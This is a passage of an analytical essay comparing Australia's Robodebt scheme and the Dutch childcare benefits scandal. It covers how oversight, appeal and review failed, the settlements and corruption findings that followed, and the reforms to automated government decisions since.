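The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts. Social Services first supplied a new in-house legal opinion, which accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to address the objections in that opinion.

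In April 2017, a month after Carney's ruling, the ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law accurately. Ministers and officials then cited the report for years against journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. The investigation probably made the scheme harder to challenge.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. But the ombudsman also chose not to question the legality of averaging in the report, despite an explanation from the department that the Royal Commission thought made no sense. The ombudsman's office raised the matter again in 2018, but the department persuaded it to leave the issue out of its 2019 report too.

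### How Robodebt ended

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaged income alone, and the court declared in the second case that this was not enough to prove a debt.

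The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $548.5 million, on top of an earlier one of $112 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants will share $475 million of the new settlement, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.7 billion that the original budget package was supposed to save.

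AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit is appealing a decision to halve its $71 million commission.

Few people have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including Morrison. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that neither official was referred for prosecution because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. Both officials had already retired.

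### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and officers examined those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officers had no information about why it flagged a file. An officer who saw a high score without the reasons for it could easily fall into automation bias.

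The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax administration had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The administration had also kept data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people when it no longer needed them. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021, well after the worst of the harm.

The model influenced which families the officers checked, but the size of the debts came from how the tax administration read the law. If a parent received €10,000 in a year but could not prove she had paid €400 of her own share of the childcare costs, she had to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the tax administration could reduce the demand to a proportionate amount, although the law had not changed.

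Investigators placed many families under suspicion without using the model, by targeting all the clients of certain childminding agencies. The national ombudsman examined one such case in 2017, involving 232 families, and found the treatment disproportionately harsh. The ombudsman recommended compensation, as an internal legal adviser had done that March, but the tax administration did not pay it at the time.

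The practice ended after a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

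### How one failure disabled the next

Both countries had the main mechanisms on paper:

| Case | Mechanism | On paper | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Review | The department would look again at a disputed debt | A way to learn from tribunal rulings |
| Robodebt | Appeal | A tribunal could cancel a debt | Published rulings and any effect on other debts |
| Robodebt | Oversight | The ombudsman could investigate on his own initiative | Truthful answers from officials |
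| Dutch benefits | Review | An officer examined each flagged file | The reason for the flag |
| Dutch benefits | Appeal | Courts could overturn a demand | A test of proportionality, until 2019 |
| Dutch benefits | Oversight | The ombudsman could recommend a remedy | The power to make anyone provide it |

Australia's ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion about Robodebt because officials misled him and he didn't press them hard enough. The Dutch ombudsman got it right, but nobody had to act on the findings, so requiring officials to answer truthfully would not have helped the parents. Making the ombudsman's findings binding in Australia would have made Robodebt harder to stop.

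The checks on Robodebt weren't independent. Cabinet and the ombudsman both relied on officials' accounts of the law, and critics then had to argue against the ombudsman's report. Several checks are much safer than one when they are independent. Four independent checks that each have an even chance of catching a fault will all miss it only about 6% of the time, but if one false account can defeat all four, that chance is closer to 50% than to 6%.

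The failures also reinforced one another at the appeal stage. Unexplained debt notices probably led to fewer appeals, and because the tribunal did not publish its rulings, each person who did appeal had to discover the fault again.

In Australia, honest legal advice to Cabinet in 2015 could have prevented nearly all the harm. Once the scheme was running, the tribunal was the most promising safeguard, because its members had already found the fault. If the department had accepted Carney's ruling, or appealed and lost, Robodebt might have ended more than two years earlier.

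In the Netherlands, the Council of State could have allowed proportionate repayment years before 2019, which would have limited the damage even to families whom the model had unfairly selected. Telling officers why the model flagged a file would have helped less, because it would not have helped families whom investigators reached through an agency.

### Was the cause political?

Another explanation is that politicians wanted to be tough on welfare and no procedure would have stopped them. Holmes gives this some support, writing that preventing another Robodebt "will depend on the will of the government of the day". Morrison had said in 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government was counting on the savings. Dutch politicians demanded stricter controls after a benefits fraud by Bulgarian gangs became public in 2013.

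The way the schemes ended counts against this explanation. The same coalition governed Australia in November 2019 as in 2015, and Morrison was by then prime minister. There is little sign that the government's attitude to welfare had softened, but it now faced two court cases and an opinion from the Solicitor-General. The Dutch court also changed its position while the same government was still in office.

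Officials hid averaging from Cabinet, which also suggests that the checks on it had some force. The Royal Commission thought that a bill to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

The two Australian inquiries differ on how much pressure came from ministers. Holmes described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The anti-corruption body accepted Morrison's evidence that he never asked to avoid legislation, and the officials who testified supported his account. It put more weight on a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and staff who knew little about social security law. Both inquiries could be right, since officials can guess what a minister would like without being given an order.

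Politics still matters because governments decide how strong the checks are, and Australia's government let the Administrative Review Council lapse. A government with enough votes could also have made income averaging legal, and the tribunal would then have had to uphold the debts. Procedures can expose a harsh policy to public opposition, but they can't stop a parliament from adopting it. This limit applies more to the Dutch scandal, because strict repayment had broad political support for years.

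### What has changed since

The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. According to the prime minister's department, the government had implemented the recommendations on legal advice by February 2026. Budget proposals must now state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question, which directly addresses the failure of 2015.

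The government also reports that it has strengthened the ombudsman's position. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a legal duty on public servants to help the ombudsman, and an offence of withholding reasonable assistance. These measures are useful against delay but may do less against lies, since officials misled the ombudsman even though knowingly giving false information to a federal body could already be a crime in 2017.

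Progress on automation has been slower. The inquiry recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026 to carry out both recommendations because the government had still not committed to them. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own framework.

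The Australian government has kept automating decisions. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a disability insurance bill for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that automation was still disputed when parliament passed the bill in August.

Most of the evidence that the Australian reforms work measures process, such as how many recommendations the government has implemented. Some of the little evidence on outcomes comes from a separate system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government began suspending the system's most severe automated penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. In October 2026 the government confirmed that these penalties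 would resume, with changes to the software and better training. The suspension suggests that officials are now more willing to stop a faulty system, but welfare advocates say the government has not shown that it fixed the unlawful decisions.

The Dutch reforms have a mixed record too. A 2020 law gave the tax administration more room to avoid disproportionate demands, a public register now lists government algorithms, and a unit of the data protection authority coordinates their supervision. Amsterdam dropped its fraud model in 2023, and civil servants resisted stereotyped advice in an experiment after the scandal. Both are encouraging, though neither shows that the reforms were the cause. But the agency that pays student grants kept using a risk profile to select students for fraud checks until 2023. Journalists exposed that the profile disproportionately selected students with a migration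 background, and the government later set aside €61 million to compensate students.

A better test would measure what happens after someone wins an appeal. For each tribunal ruling that finds a legal fault in an automated system, Australia could publish how many other people the fault affected, how many of their cases the department reopened, and how long that took. After Carney's ruling in March 2017, the department reopened no other cases until the scheme collapsed more than two years later.
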